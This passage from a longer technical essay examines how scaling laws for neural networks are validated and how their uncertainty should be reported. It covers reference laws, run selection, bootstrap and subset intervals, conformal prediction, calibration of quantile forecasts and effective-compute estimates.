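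The team also tested four rules for choosing which curve to measure next. Choosing the curve with the most uncertain prediction gave the steadiest results for a given number of curves. For a given amount of compute, measuring the smallest models first had a lower average area once total compute passed 2 × 10^5 petaFLOPs, though with more variation. The ranking of these rules therefore depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of curves or the amount of compute, even with a single reference.

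Schram and colleagues note that the law from these 30 curves differs from the one they got from 90 curves. Both laws describe nanoGPT models over the same range of compute, and the team has used each as the ground truth in one of its papers.

### A law known in advance

In a simulation, the true law is known because the researcher chooses it. In the halving study, Schram and colleagues simulated learning curves for 20 models using the three-term formula with the refitted Chinchilla values. Pearce and Song had used the same simulation to explain Kaplan's exponent. The range of interest was 10^14 to about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs. Schram and colleagues tried the predictive version of halving in two ways. One fitted the law only to the curves that the budget covered. The other also used the Gaussian process's predictions of how those curves would continue.

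| Budget in petaFLOPs | Area, paid-for curves only | Area, with predicted continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 5.84 | 0.51 |
| 10^4 | 3.88 | 0.36 |
| 10^5 | 2.17 | 0.00 |

The curves covered by the compute budget gave a poor law on their own. Even the largest budget was only 10^20 FLOPs for all 20 models, so no curve could reach the top of the range. The predicted continuations filled the gap, and with the largest budget the area rounded to 0.00. No test on real curves shows this kind of error as clearly, because the references in those tests cover a narrower range and contain errors of their own.

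One objection to the simulation is that it assumes the formula it is meant to test. This matters less than usual here, because the Gaussian process was not given the three-term formula and had to learn the shape of the curves. But the simulated curves were smooth and all came from one formula, which makes it easy to predict one curve from another. Real curves have noise, changes in learning rate and the occasional bad run. The team did add three kinds of noise to other simulated curves, but for those they measured only the lowest loss, not the accuracy of the law.

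The simulation's three-term formula includes an irreducible loss, but the team fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. No straight line can match the formula exactly over nearly seven orders of magnitude, so even in a simulation, an area of zero means agreement with the best line for this range. A more demanding test would repeat the simulation with several formulas, including one in which the benefit of extra text depends on model size, and check whether the method works for all of them. The Gaussian process also gives upper and lower limits for the law, but the team did not test how often the true law lies between them.

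### Choosing runs to predict expensive ones

In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li and colleagues judge each fit by how well it predicts held-out, high-cost runs, without using a reference law. Their method picks one run at a time from a pool of candidates, each with a known cost and an unknown loss.

It begins with the cheapest runs, about two and a half for each value in the formula. It then fits the formula from 64 starting points and groups the resulting fits by their predictions for the expensive runs. Each group represents one plausible forecast. The uncertainty of the overall forecast has two parts:

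uncertainty = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups

The method scores each remaining run by dividing the expected reduction in this total by the run's cost to the power of 0.4. A run that costs 100 times more therefore needs about 6.3 times the expected reduction to get the same score. Suppose two groups predict losses of 2.0 and 2.2 for an expensive model. The result of a small run can show which group is closer if they predict different losses for it, such as 2.80 and 2.86, and the noise is small enough, but not if both predict 2.90. After each new result, the method refits the formula and scores the remaining runs again.

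The benchmark uses published runs and has eight tasks and 65 formulas. Li and colleagues measure accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average loss of the held-out runs. They set scores below −1 to −1. The table compares fits that used 10 percent of the pool's total cost with a fit to every run in the pool.

| Task | Random choice | Li and colleagues' choice | All runs |
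|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Parallel copies of the input | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Networks split into experts | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Repeated training text | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Farseer runs | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Mixture of text sources (50 percent of cost) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Share of the network in use (50 percent of cost) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

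The chosen runs predicted the expensive ones at least as well as the full pool did in every task. This is possible because the full fit also has to match many cheap runs, which can pull the curve away from the expensive runs if the formula is slightly wrong. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the full fit "is not an oracle upper bound". Their result also weakens the case for using such a fit as ground truth, because a method that predicts large models better than the full fit must differ from it, and measuring the area between the curves would treat that difference as an error.

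Choosing runs to improve the forecast explains more of the gain than avoiding cheap runs does. Fits to the chosen runs had an average R² of 0.79, against 0.61 for fits to the more expensive half of each pool. At the same budgets, a standard rule that tries to determine the formula's fitted values as precisely as possible also averaged 0.61. Another standard rule, which reduces the forecast's uncertainty but considers only the best fit so far, averaged 0.77, so keeping track of several plausible fits adds fairly little on average.

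The method may also recommend good training settings before its predictions are accurate. With one formula, after using 1 percent of the budget, it recommended a learning rate and batch size in the low-loss region for a model with a billion parameters. At that budget, the average R² across all ten formulas for that task was −0.66.

The benchmark is easier than a new problem would be, because most of the formulas came from the top of a public leaderboard and Li and colleagues left out one task whose formulas fitted poorly even with all the data. They acknowledge that the method may fail if the loss changes abruptly at a scale that the cheap runs don't reach. A developer working with a new architecture wouldn't know in advance whether that would happen.

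### Forecasts of finished runs

Held-out runs are most convincing when researchers publish their forecast before they know the result, because they cannot then adjust the formula or drop runs that don't fit it. Marin's *About Delphi* reports one such forecast, of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it was right to within 0.2 percent.

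The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Each run in the fit used at most 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. The law's predictions for five later models, the largest of which used 113 times that compute, were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most.

The Delphi forecast's error of 0.2 percent is about as large as the random variation between small repeated runs, so the forecast might have looked a little better or worse if the large run had started from other random values. Testing at several held-out scales with repeated runs would be more informative, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends both as tests of extrapolation. It also warns that changing the optimizer or the training text can change the curve, so a method that succeeds with one recipe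 may not succeed with another.

Compute is also limited, and the run that would best test the law is among the most valuable for fitting it. *Small-Scale Experiments* shows how to divide a compute budget across scales to minimize forecast error. In its example with four scales, most of the compute goes to a few runs at the scale nearest the target. A researcher who holds those runs out gets a real test but a worse law. If they then add the runs back and refit, they have no test of the final version.

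### When a score is informative

Schram and colleagues could reply that their comparison doesn't need a true law. They fix the range of compute and the set of models in advance, and compare both methods with the same line. A developer who would otherwise train all the selected models needs to know whether halving gives the same answer for less money. The law fitted to those fully trained models is the right reference for that, whether or not it holds for larger models.

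This is a good defence of relative comparisons, but it works only if the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reference. The areas themselves show when that is a danger. Let a₁ and a₂ be the distances from an estimate to two references, and d the distance between the references. As with distances on a map, going by way of the estimate cannot be shorter than going directly:

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ d ≤ a₁ + a₂

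With 20 models and 10^4 petaFLOPs, plain halving has average areas of 0.12 and 0.06 against the two references, so the references must be between 0.06 and 0.18 apart on average. The gap between them is at least as large as the distance from plain halving to the nearer reference, and larger than any difference between the two methods in the table, which is at most 0.04.

The same inequality implies that changing the reference can move each method's score by at most d. The two scores could move in opposite directions, so a lead is sure to survive the change only if it is greater than 2d, which here means at least 0.12. The results therefore indicate that both methods come about as close to the references as the references are to each other, but they don't show which method is better.

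The recommended model size can be judged in the same way. For Gopher's budget, careful fits to the Chinchilla runs give sizes from 72 billion to 124 billion parameters. If a cheaper method gave 90 billion, it would be 25 percent above the lowest and 27 percent below the highest, and neither figure would be much evidence of its quality. A result of 300 billion would be far from all of them, so its error would be informative even without agreement on the true law.

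For held-out runs, random variation between repeated runs takes the place of d. On the seven large Delphi runs, the three-term formula's average error of 0.149 nats is far greater than any variation seen in small repeated experiments, so it is a real failure of that fit. The two better forecasts had errors of 0.018 and 0.009, which differ by little more than the variation between single runs. Ranking those two with confidence would require repeated runs at large scale, which hardly anyone can afford. Calculating the distance between two fitted laws, by contrast, takes very little computation. Schram and colleagues had both laws in every trial and could have reported that distance beside the scores.

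## How should the uncertainty of a scaling law be reported?

Readers can judge a scaling law only if they know how its authors obtained it, and many papers leave this out. In their survey of 51 scaling papers, Li and colleagues counted how many provided each kind of information:

| What the paper provides | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
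| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of how performance was measured | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

Two thirds of the surveyed papers publish neither scores nor saved models. Refitting their laws means reading the losses off a chart, as Besiroglu's team did for Chinchilla. According to the survey, most of the papers also don't meaningfully validate their laws. The rest mostly check whether models a few orders of magnitude larger stay on the curve.

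Missing details can make a law impossible to reproduce. When Li and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's formula, they consistently got a law under which the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan's team reported so little about its procedure.

### A checklist and a refitting experiment

The survey proposes a checklist with four parts. The first covers the formula, its variables and its assumptions. The second covers how many models the researchers trained, the models' sizes and training text, how the researchers counted parameters and compute, and how they chose settings such as the learning rate. The third covers which checkpoints and test text the losses come from, and whether the researchers smoothed or interpolated the losses. The fourth covers the fit, including the penalty, the search algorithm, its starting values and any runs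 the researchers dropped.

Confidence intervals appear only in the checklist's last question, as one of three ways to judge whether a law is correct. The checklist has no question about repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting parameters and the order of its data. A researcher could answer every question without indicating how far off the law's exponents might be.

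To show that these details matter, Li and colleagues refitted laws to three sets of runs: 245 Chinchilla runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Replacing a detailed count of operations with 6ND had no visible effect, but the range of tokens per parameter mattered a great deal. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave an optimum above 22, so a researcher who had started with either range would have found support for it.

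The fitted law could also depend on where the search started. A search that started from Hoffmann's published values returned almost the same law as his for the Chinchilla runs, although a search from 4,500 starting points found one that fit those runs better.

The team's charts mark the smallest and largest recommended model sizes at the compute budgets of GPT-2, Chinchilla and Llama 3. Other papers could easily copy this format, which shows readers the range of recommendations in units they can use.

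### What an interval includes

An interval describes how much an estimate would vary if some part of the study had been different. Most methods vary only one or two of the parts that could differ. Many published intervals come from a bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap randomly draws the same number of runs from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the law. The spread of the estimates over many such refits gives the interval.

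| Source of uncertainty | How to measure it | Does an ordinary bootstrap include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measuring each loss | Use more test text | Partly |
| Training seed | Repeat runs with new seeds | Partly, but not if a shared seed shifts all runs together |
| Search for the best fit | Use more starting points or a certified search | No |
| Formula | Fit several formulas | No |
| Choice of model sizes and training lengths | Refit without the smallest runs, the largest runs or one ratio | No, apart from chance differences |
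| Training recipe | Train new runs with other text, architectures or settings | No |

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) state these limits unusually clearly in *M3*, a small study of financial data. They fitted the three-term formula to the losses of transformers that predict the next order in a stock market, training five model sizes on four amounts of data, with one run for each combination. They used a residual bootstrap instead of resampling runs. After fitting the law to all 20 losses, they calculated the difference between each loss and its fitted value on a log scale. They then drew 20 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, added them to the fitted log losses to make 20 artificial losses, and refitted the law.

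Repeating this 2,000 times gave α = 0.379, with a 90 percent interval from 0.281 to 0.485, and β = 0.312, with an interval from 0.211 to 0.423. Zhang and colleagues state that these intervals take the formula and the grid as given and leave out variation between repeated runs. Each difference does include random variation from its run, but it also includes any error in the formula, and the two can't be separated with only one run per combination.

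The errors in one of their tests suggest that the formula may be slightly wrong. They predicted the losses of the largest model from the four smaller ones. The errors were +1.12, −0.11, −0.27 and +0.60 percent, in order of increasing data. A data curve with the wrong shape would leave this kind of pattern, positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Four errors are too few to establish that the shape is wrong, but even if the pattern is real, the bootstrap would treat it as random noise.

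Separate intervals for α and β also don't give an interval for the exponent of the best model size, β/(α+β), which is 0.45 here. Combining the extreme ends of the two intervals gives 0.30 to 0.60, but this is probably too wide, because both extremes would have to occur together. A better interval comes from calculating β/(α+β) in each of the 2,000 refits and reporting the spread. The same method works for a recommended model size or a predicted loss.

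A bootstrap can also give a narrow interval around a wrong answer. *Practical Scaling Laws* tests the three-term formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, using models that saw the same images many times. The formula has no term for this repetition. On the runs with the most compute, its typical error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 39 percent. That error barely changed over 200 bootstrap refits, with a 95 percent interval of 0.328 to 0.334.

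### Refits that share too many runs

Some teams refit the law to random subsets containing, say, 90 percent of the runs, and present the spread as a confidence interval. This interval is too narrow. Any two sets of 90 runs out of 100 share at least 80, so their fits differ much less than fits to new sets of 100 runs would.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for an average. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. The average of m runs, drawn from those n without repeats, varies around the full average with variance

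(σ²/m)·(1 − m/n)

Dividing by σ²/n and taking the square root gives

spread of the subset averages / standard error = √((n − m)/m)

Refitting on subsets of 90 percent of the runs gives a spread that is √(0.1/0.9), or about 0.33, times the right one, so the interval should be three times as wide. With 80 percent, it should be twice as wide. Only subsets of half the runs give the right spread. These factors apply to averages and are approximate for fitted exponents, but with enough runs an exponent behaves much like an average.

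Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, used subsets of 90 percent. They studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times and use only some of their parameters, grouped into "experts", for each token. Their law treats each extra pass as if it added parameters. κ₁ sets the largest possible gain, κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to approach that gain, and θ sets how much both depend on the share of parameters in use. The team refitted the law 100 times:

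| Value | Full fit | Reported 90% interval | Interval widened threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁ | 0.368 | 0.366 to 0.372 | 0.361 to 0.381 |
| κ₂ | 1.404 | 1.390 to 1.424 | 1.361 to 1.466 |
| θ | 0.329 | 0.318 to 0.335 | 0.298 to 0.348 |

The wider intervals are still fairly narrow, and may be too narrow, because the team drew individual loss measurements rather than whole runs. Their grid has 450 combinations of settings and the fit uses more than 1,000 measurements, so many measurements probably come from the same runs. If two measurements share an error, they provide little more information than one. Drawing whole runs would account for these shared errors.

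Chen and colleagues also report intervals for the best design under a memory limit. All 100 refits gave the same design at each limit, and the team takes this as confirmation that the law gives robust estimates. But the algorithm could choose from only five model sizes, so a small change in the law would rarely change the choice. At the largest memory limit, it chose a model with 1.6 billion active parameters, while the largest model used to fit the law had 1.0 billion, so agreement between refits cannot show whether the law holds at the chosen size.

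Hoffmann's team used random subsets of 80 percent of the runs for Chinchilla. If they drew each subset without repeats, this alone made their interval about two times too narrow. The interval was about 50 times too narrow in total, so the main cause was the search that stopped early.

Resampling can also exaggerate the evidence that one formula is better than another. *Practical Scaling Laws* fits two formulas to 200 bootstrap samples and counts how often each predicts the held-out runs better. It then applies a test that treats the 200 comparisons as independent coin tosses. A formula that wins 62 percent of them gets a p-value below 0.001. With 2,000 samples, 54 percent would be enough. Drawing more samples can therefore lower the p-value without adding any new runs. The share of wins is still useful, but it should be reported without the p-value.

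### The average curve and the next run

Even when a scaling law's curve is estimated precisely, its prediction for a single run can be uncertain. An interval for the curve gives a range for the average loss across many runs of the same size. An interval for a new run also has to account for random variation between runs.

If every point in a straight-line fit has random error σ and a weight w_j in the forecast, then

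standard error of the curve = σ·√(Σw_j²)

standard error for a new run = σ·√(1 + Σw_j²)

In the earlier example of five budgets and a target 100 times beyond the largest, the squared weights add up to 1.8. Repeating every run reduces that sum but leaves the 1 unchanged:

| Runs in the fit | Standard error of the curve | Standard error for a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34σ | 1.67σ |
| 20 | 0.67σ | 1.20σ |
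| 100 | 0.30σ | 1.04σ |

With 100 runs, the interval for a new run is more than three times as wide as the interval for the curve. A researcher who tests a forecast against one large run needs the wider interval, or they will mistake ordinary random variation for a failure of the law. A developer choosing a model size needs the narrower interval, because they want the size with the lowest average loss. Both intervals assume that the formula is correct, that the floor is known and that large runs are as noisy as small ones.

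### Conformal prediction

*Practical Scaling Laws* recommends conformal prediction for measuring the uncertainty of a predicted loss, after its own formula did worse than another formula in two of 18 tests. The method uses past prediction errors to calculate an interval and doesn't require the formula to be correct.

In the simplest version, a researcher sets some runs aside for calibration and fits the law to the others. The researcher then uses the law to predict each calibration run and records the size of the error, for example the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The errors are sorted from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent interval with n calibration runs, the researcher multiplies n + 1 by 0.9, rounds up, and takes the error at that position. The interval extends by that amount on both sides of the new prediction.

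With 19 calibration runs, this is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 0.012 and the law predicts a loss of 2.00 for a new model, the interval is 1.976 to 2.024.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. Suppose the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling all 20 would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It has a 90 percent chance of ranking 18 or lower, in which case the measured loss falls inside the interval.

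This assumption is less reliable for extrapolation, because the new run deliberately uses more compute than any of the calibration runs, and errors often grow with distance. For example, in the computer vision paper *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) fitted a law for accuracy to runs that processed at most 50 million images, counting repeats, and tested it on runs that processed up to 400 million. The table gives the average error of their new formula, in percentage points of accuracy, for four of their seven collections.

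| Training images | Error on fitted runs | Error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (driving) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Maxar (satellite) | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| nuPlan (driving) | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.80 | 9.48 |

The first column understates what a separate calibration set would show, because the formula was fitted to those runs. But an interval calibrated on small ImageNet runs would very probably have been far too narrow for the large ones. The team could not have told from the small runs that ImageNet would be so much worse than Waymo.

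The problem may not appear in shorter extrapolations. In *M3*, the largest model is about 3.5 times the size of the next largest, and predicting its losses from the four smaller models gave an average error of 0.53 percent. Leaving out one of the three middle sizes gave errors from 0.40 to 0.70 percent.

Researchers can make calibration more realistic by using errors from extrapolations as long as the one they plan to make. To predict 100 times beyond their largest run, they could repeatedly fit the law to runs below a smaller budget, predict runs at 100 times that budget, and collect the errors. This assumes that a hundredfold extrapolation is about equally hard at every scale, which is more plausible than assuming that small and large runs are exchangeable. But it needs many expensive runs. Delphi's seven held-out runs could support an interval with at most 87.5 percent coverage, because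 a new error would have a one-in-eight chance of being the largest.

### Checking whether intervals are honest

An 80 percent interval should contain the result about 80 percent of the time. Testing this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and scaling papers rarely include such a test.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks. Trained on 144 earlier runs, the network takes results from the first 20 percent of a training run and predicts the rest. It reports the uncertainty of each prediction as five quantiles, including the 10th and 90th percentiles.

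The network learns these values through a penalty called pinball loss. For the 90 percent quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 times the error when it is too high. The penalty for a low prediction is therefore nine times the penalty for a high one with an error of the same size, so the average penalty is lowest when the prediction is too low only a tenth of the time.

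The interval from the 10 percent to the 90 percent quantile should contain 80 percent of the measured accuracies. The main network's intervals contained 77.6 percent, which is close. For a version of the network without information about the language model's loss, the intervals contained only 74.6 percent, which makes them noticeably overconfident.

These are overall rates, which can look good even when the intervals are too wide for familiar models and too narrow for new ones. A calibration check for a scaling law should therefore report coverage separately for each distance of extrapolation. Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction to their quantiles, but this would help with unseen runs only if those runs resembled the calibration runs.

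### Several defensible fits

Resampling cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of formula, penalty and runs. The simplest way to report it is to repeat the analysis with each reasonable choice and publish every result. One example is a table for the Chinchilla runs that extends four laws from Gopher's compute budget to one 100 times larger.

| Law fitted to the Chinchilla runs | Best size at Gopher's budget | Best size at 100 times that | Tokens per parameter at the larger budget |
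|---|---|---|---|
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 765 billion | 16 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 124 billion | 1.7 trillion | 3 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber penalty | 117 billion | 1.5 trillion | 4 |
| Liu and Gore, exponents of one third | 63 billion | 630 billion | 24 |

The range of values in such a table is not a confidence interval, because the four analyses are not a random sample and a fifth could widen the range. An average would also be misleading, because it would hide the choices that cause the disagreement. Prediction envelopes belong beside the table because they measure a different ambiguity, which is how much predictions vary among near-optimal fits of one formula.

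Reporting how much compute a wrong choice would waste also helps. Suppose the refit is right and a developer follows the squared-error law instead. The larger model would waste about a tenth of the compute at Gopher's budget and about a fifth at 100 times that budget. The waste is about the same if the squared-error law is right and the developer follows the refit. Choosing the wrong side of a 70 percent disagreement about model size therefore wastes fairly little compute at Gopher's budget, and a developer might reasonably choose the smaller model because it costs less to run.

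### Predictions made in advance

Publishing a prediction before the run finishes, as Marin did for Delphi, prevents researchers from adjusting the law to fit the result. The test of the largest model in *M3* lacks this safeguard because Zhang and colleagues already had all 20 losses.

If a forecast gives an interval instead of a single value, readers can check whether it was overconfident as well as how far off it was. A useful registered prediction would therefore fix the recipe, the test text, the runs used in the fit and the formula, and then give quantiles for the final loss of a new run. It should also state what happens to the forecast if the team changes the recipe partway through the run, because the forecast assumes the original recipe.

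Pinball loss can score such forecasts. Suppose one team gives 1.95 and 1.99 as its 10 and 90 percent quantiles, and another gives 1.90 and 2.04. If the measured loss is 1.97, the narrower forecast scores better, with a total penalty of 0.004 compared with 0.014. If the measured loss is 2.01, the wider forecast scores better, with a total penalty of 0.014 compared with 0.024. Very wide intervals therefore score poorly, even though they almost always contain the result.

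One run cannot show whether a team's intervals are the right width. With seven runs, as in Delphi's held-out set, correct and independent 90 percent intervals would miss three or more results only about 2.6 percent of the time, so three misses would be good evidence of overconfidence. Having no misses would be only weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, because intervals that cover just 70 percent of results would also produce no misses about 8 percent of the time.

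### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often express the improvement from a better method as a gain in effective compute, meaning how many times as much compute an older method would need to reach the same loss. Calculating that gain usually requires a scaling law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the Chinchilla formula as exact when it calculates the extra compute needed when following Kaplan, so its estimate leaves out the uncertainty in the formula.

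That uncertainty can be large. The calculation starts with the model size that Kaplan's law recommends and finds its predicted loss under a chosen version of the Chinchilla law. It then finds the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain from switching to the better split:

| Law taken as true | Gain at Gopher's budget | Gain at 100 times that |
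|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's original fit | 5.4 | 31 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 | 14 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Liu and Gore, exponents of one third | 3.6 | 15 |

The original fit came from the search that stopped too early, so forecasters have good reason to discard it. The other three still differ by a factor of almost three at the larger budget. At that budget, the optimal model under Kaplan's law has about 14 trillion parameters, far more than any model in the Chinchilla runs. All four gains depend on the formula holding at that size.

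Uncertainty about the compute needed to reach a given loss makes it harder to predict when models will reach it. The prediction envelopes for four real sets of runs differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed. If training budgets grow fourfold each year, those factors correspond to about 1.9 and 3.6 years. Faster growth would shorten these gaps, but the growth rate also has to be forecast.

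Random variation between runs also matters when a forecaster compares only a few models. Under the refitted law, a 0.01 change in loss near Chinchilla's scale corresponds to a roughly 40 percent change in compute. One set of small repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.008 in loss, and a deviation of that size would shift an estimate of effective compute by about a third. Large runs may vary less, but few teams have repeated them.

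Most people who read AI forecasts care about what models can do, and an interval for the loss alone leaves out the error added by converting loss into ability. Hu and colleagues measured this error by giving a standard S-shaped curve the true future loss of each model, so that none of the error came from forecasting loss. The curve's predictions of accuracy were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 points for the researchers' neural network, which did not see the future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large on model families absent from the fit as on new runs of familiar models.
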